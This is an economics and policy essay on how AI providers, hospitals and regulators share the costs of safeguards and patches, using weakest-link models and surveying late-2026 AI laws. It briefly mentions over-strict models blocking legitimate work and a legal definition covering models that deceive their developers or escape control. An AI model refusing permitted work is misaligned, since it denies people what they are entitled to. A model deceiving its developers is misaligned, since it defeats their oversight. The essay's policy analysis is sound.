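The risk of an outage grows with the number of updates an operator installs. An operator that installs 200 updates a year, each with a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, should expect one outage a year. If AI tools find five times as many flaws and the operator installs 1,000 updates, it should expect five outages, unless it tests the updates better.

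A flaw stays open while its patch is being tested. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and a week of testing reduces that to 0.5%. Testing then saves $15,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of one during that week is below 0.3%. Attackers who use AI to study a new patch can push the chance above 0.3% within days, and the operator then does better to install the patch untested and accept more outages.

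A large company can install a fix sooner by first testing it on a copy of its systems or on a few machines. Many operators of critical systems lack the equipment and staff to do this, and Rescorla argues that public money and guidance could help them more than most. Without such help, a small hospital has to choose between leaving a known flaw in place and installing a fix that might shut down its records system, and it bears the consequences of either mistake itself.

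## Why parties join or stay out, and what the law requires

An AI company that adds a safeguard against a published jailbreak mostly protects other people, whereas a hospital that installs a software patch at least protects itself. The company's safeguard may not protect those people if the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model. Adding it takes engineering time, blocks some legitimate requests and drives away some customers, while the benefit depends on what other companies do. Distributed safeguards therefore need enough organisations to accept these drawbacks, even though none can make the effort worthwhile by acting alone.

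### Weakest links and total effort

Economists call something a "public good" if it benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the standard theory, which adds up everyone's contributions, doesn't fit every case. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the smallest contribution sets the level of the good for everyone. If one success is enough, only the largest contribution counts, which Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule.

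The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems. Each party i gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of its own effort x, so it chooses the effort that maximises

v_i × P(F) − c_i × x_i

P is the probability that the system works. F combines everyone's effort and can be the sum, the minimum or the maximum.

For example, let P = 1 − e^(−F), so that each extra unit of effort adds less protection than the one before. A company acting alone then stops adding effort when the probability P reaches 1 − c/v, which is 90% if its benefit is ten times its unit cost and 50% if its benefit is twice its unit cost.

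When efforts add up, the first company provides the 90% by itself and the second does nothing, because it already has more protection than it would provide on its own. Under the weakest-link rule, the first company gains nothing by doing more than the second, so they reach 50% at best. They may also stay at a lower level, since neither can increase protection by raising its own effort alone.

If both companies have the same unit cost, a planner who counted the benefits and costs of both would choose 92% when efforts add up and 83% under the weakest-link rule. The shortfall is therefore much larger under the weakest-link rule. This seems to conflict with Hirshleifer's finding that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary ones, and with Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, which confirmed that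 free riding was lowest under that rule. The results differ because they depend on how alike the parties are. In Varian's model, identical parties can reach the ideal level under the weakest-link rule, but AI providers differ greatly in what they earn, what their models can do and how much they care about misuse.

A safeguard that each provider installs separately is a weakest-link good against attackers who can choose their provider, because they can go to the least protected one. Other people misuse whichever model they already have, and every provider that installs the fix stops some of them, so against this group the safeguard is closer to a total-effort good.

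Joint safeguards are mostly total-effort goods, meaning that each company's records add to what the group can detect. A company that reads the others' warnings without contributing any still benefits. But if one company holds the only record that links the parts of a project an attacker has split up, its refusal to share it can defeat the whole effort.

Complementary safeguards also resemble the total-effort case when an attacker has to get past all of them, since a strong check at one point can make up for a weak one elsewhere. An AI company and the firms that screen DNA orders can then free ride on each other. The weakest-link rule applies again among the DNA firms.

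In Varian's model, adding parties helps when efforts add up, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can provide protection cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, adding parties lowers the level of protection for everyone, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive.

### When everyone would join if the others did

Weakest-link cooperation can fail even if every party wants it to succeed. Suppose ten providers can each pay 2 for a safeguard that is worth 5 to each of them, but only if all ten adopt it. Each gains 3 if they all join. A provider that thinks each of the other nine will join with probability p, independently of the rest, expects a benefit of

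5 × p^9

At 95% confidence, the expected benefit is 3.15, which is more than the cost, so the provider joins. At 90%, it is 1.94, and the provider stays out. The threshold is about 90.3%. With 20 providers, the expected benefit at 95% confidence falls to 1.89, so the provider stays out.

A credible commitment reduces the number of parties that a provider has to guess about. If five of the other nine have already installed the safeguard and let outsiders test it, only four are uncertain. At 90% confidence in each of those four, the expected benefit is 3.28 and the provider joins. Similarly, Varian found that when one of two parties acts first and the other can see what it did, they reach the best of the possible weakest-link outcomes.

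The ten providers can sign an agreement under which none of them owes anything until all have signed, so no provider risks going first. The agreement would also need a common test of the safeguards, since a provider could otherwise sign and then install one that barely works.

A subsidy of 1 per provider lowers the confidence each needs from 90.3% to about 84%. A sponsor could do better by promising to refund the full cost of 2 to anyone who joins if the others don't. If the providers believe the promise, all ten join and the sponsor pays nothing.

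A legal duty with a fine of 1 has the same effect on the decision as a subsidy of 1, and a fine above 2 makes joining worthwhile whatever the others do. But the duty has to cover all ten parties. If it covers only nine, and the tenth is abroad and has a 30% chance of joining, the nine each pay 2 for an expected benefit of 1.5.

Reassurance stops working if one provider gains more by refusing than by joining. If the tenth provider could win customers worth 4 from its stricter competitors by refusing, it would refuse even when certain that the other nine would join, because joining is worth only 3. A fine for refusing or a payment for joining would make joining the better choice if it were more than 1. The other nine could afford the payment, since they gain 27 between them if the tenth joins, but paying one holdout gives the rest a reason to hold out as well.

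Most real cases are less demanding than this example, because a safeguard usually does some good even if only nine of ten providers adopt it. Providers also influence each other's decisions. If the other nine all make the same choice as the market leader, and the leader is 90% likely to join, the expected benefit is 4.5 instead of 1.94. Persuading one prominent company may therefore help more than making every provider slightly more confident that the others will join.

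### What keeps providers out

A company that acknowledges a jailbreak report creates evidence that it knew about the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later retreated from its support. The episode shows that developers take liability seriously, but it doesn't show that any of them ignored a report because of liability. A record can also help a company in court if it shows that the company fixed the flaw quickly.

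Varian's model helps show which liability rule would encourage companies to join. Under strict liability, a party pays for a failure however careful it was. This can work when efforts add up, provided the liability falls on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. It doesn't work well for a weakest-link good, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to protect its own link. A negligence rule works better. The court sets a standard of care, and a party that meets it owes nothing. Each party also knows from the standard what to expect of the others. For a published jailbreak, the standard could be to pass a common test within a set number of days after receiving a report.

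Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some made for good reasons. The Frontier Model Forum designed its information-sharing agreement to comply with that law, and warns that information-sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Sending a competitor the details of a jailbreak probably carries little antitrust risk. An agreement to turn away the same customers, or to block the same kinds of request, looks more like an agreement to limit what the companies sell. A replicated safeguard may need such an agreement. If a law required the safeguard, each company could install it without an agreement with its competitors.

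Some customers leave for less strict services. The security team at Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model after American models refused to help, and Z.ai's staff chose models whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic presumably didn't mind losing Z.ai, which was trying to copy Fable, but any provider would want to keep defenders such as Hugging Face's team. These are only two cases, and nobody appears to have measured how many customers stricter safeguards drive away.

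Developers of open-weight models can't promise that a safeguard will stay in place after people download their models, so a legal duty on them would have to apply before release. Some may also gain by staying out, because part of the appeal of their models is that users can remove the restrictions.

Providers in other countries may be beyond a law's practical reach even when its wording covers them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes effectively every major developer in the world. But Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the cap for a first violation is only 0.2% of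 that threshold. A foreign company with little business in the United States could ignore the fine, and even an American one might gain more than the fine by refusing to comply.

### The case against the same duty for everyone

A uniform duty removes doubt about what competitors will do and stops companies from winning customers by skipping safeguards. But its costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If an annual audit costs $500,000, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the audit, while one with $2 million spends 25%.

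The three state laws deal with this by exempting smaller developers from their most expensive requirements. An exemption can leave a service more open to attack, but how much more depends on the model it uses. A small company that resells Claude still has Anthropic's classifiers in front of it, while a small host of a capable open-weight model may have no classifier.

Uniform duties could also lead companies to block more legitimate work. Regulators can more easily identify an attack that a company missed than count the harmless requests it refused. If only missed attacks lead to fines, a cautious company will tighten its safeguards and accept more false positives.

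Large companies may gain power over smaller ones because they have staff who can help write the standards and can reserve qualified auditors early. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of such auditors at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack auditing experience. A standard that specifies one technique could also commit every company to the large companies' approach, including its weaknesses.

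These objections are strongest against rules that require everyone to use the same technique or file the same paperwork. Regulators could instead require a result, such as passing a common test for a published jailbreak while keeping false positives below a limit. They could also base the duty on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company offering it. Small hosts of powerful models would then need help with the cost, and subsidizing them might be cheaper than exempting them.

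### The law in December 2026

Most current and proposed rules apply to each developer separately. Few cover the repair of a safeguard after someone publishes a way around it.

| Measure | Status | Whom it reaches | Reporting or repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearinghouse, Gold Eagle | Operating since July 2026 | Volunteers along the software supply chain | Neither |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Each frontier developer | Reporting, after certain serious incidents |
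| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Mainly each developer | Reporting of serious incidents, and repair only through a general duty to reduce risk |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Not law | Mainly each developer | No duty yet |
| China's planned AI legislation | Announced | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

The clearinghouse comes from President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required the Treasury to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. Together they would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm any they find and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) said in its launch announcement of 14 July that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports.

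Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement did not name the participants or say whether software makers had promised to write patches and operators had promised to install them. The announcement also did not say how long participants would keep findings among themselves before disclosing them to anyone else.

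Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, warned before the launch that the clearinghouse might function "like a committee" and stall after collecting information, according to *Policy Pulse*. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse's funding is also uncertain, as *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 financial year.

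Gold Eagle covers flaws in ordinary software, so it supports defences outside the AI provider but offers no clear way to report a jailbreak. The order also sets up voluntary government testing of powerful models before release, and states that nothing in that part authorises compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Ten days after signing the order, the government used export-control law to force Fable 5 offline, so its voluntary approach did not rule out compelling a single developer.

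The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York will have the same time limits from January 2027, while California's law, already in force, generally allows 15 days.

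A published jailbreak is not a critical safety incident by itself. The Illinois definition covers deaths or injuries that follow from stolen model weights or loss of control, models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, and catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, so even a very damaging attack might not count if a hacker used a jailbroken model for advice and directed every step.

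The Act excludes harm from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's jailbroken model would have given the same one.

The Act does not expressly require developers to repair weaknesses. From 2028, however, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can fine those that don't. A developer whose framework set a 30-day limit for repairing serious jailbreaks would have to meet it. The Act also doesn't require developers to tell each other about incidents. State officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but the Act doesn't mention competitors whose models might have the same weakness. It exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, which may ease some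 of the fear of creating a record, but it leaves other legal remedies in place.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to businesses that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them against attack, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The duty to reduce risk could require a developer to repair its safeguards after a serious jailbreak becomes public, but the Act sets no deadline for the repair.

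Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to covering a whole supply chain. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are using, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for successive reports. From December 2027, they must also repair flaws in their products and report any flaw they find in a component to its maker. The law is for ordinary products and probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. An equivalent law for jailbreaks would require a product company that discovered one to tell the model's developer, and would require the developer to fix it.

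In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. The bill came from a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought it would do more harm than good because of how far it overrode state laws.

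By December the proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers might not be liable under that provision when someone deliberately misuses a jailbroken model. The regulator could force a developer to fix a model by blocking it, but if the same jailbreak worked on five companies' models, the regulator would have to act against each of them.

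China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Standards that broad could cover deployers as well as developers. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI already impose a limited duty to repair. A public service that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to copies of Chinese open-weight models that people elsewhere run on their own machines.
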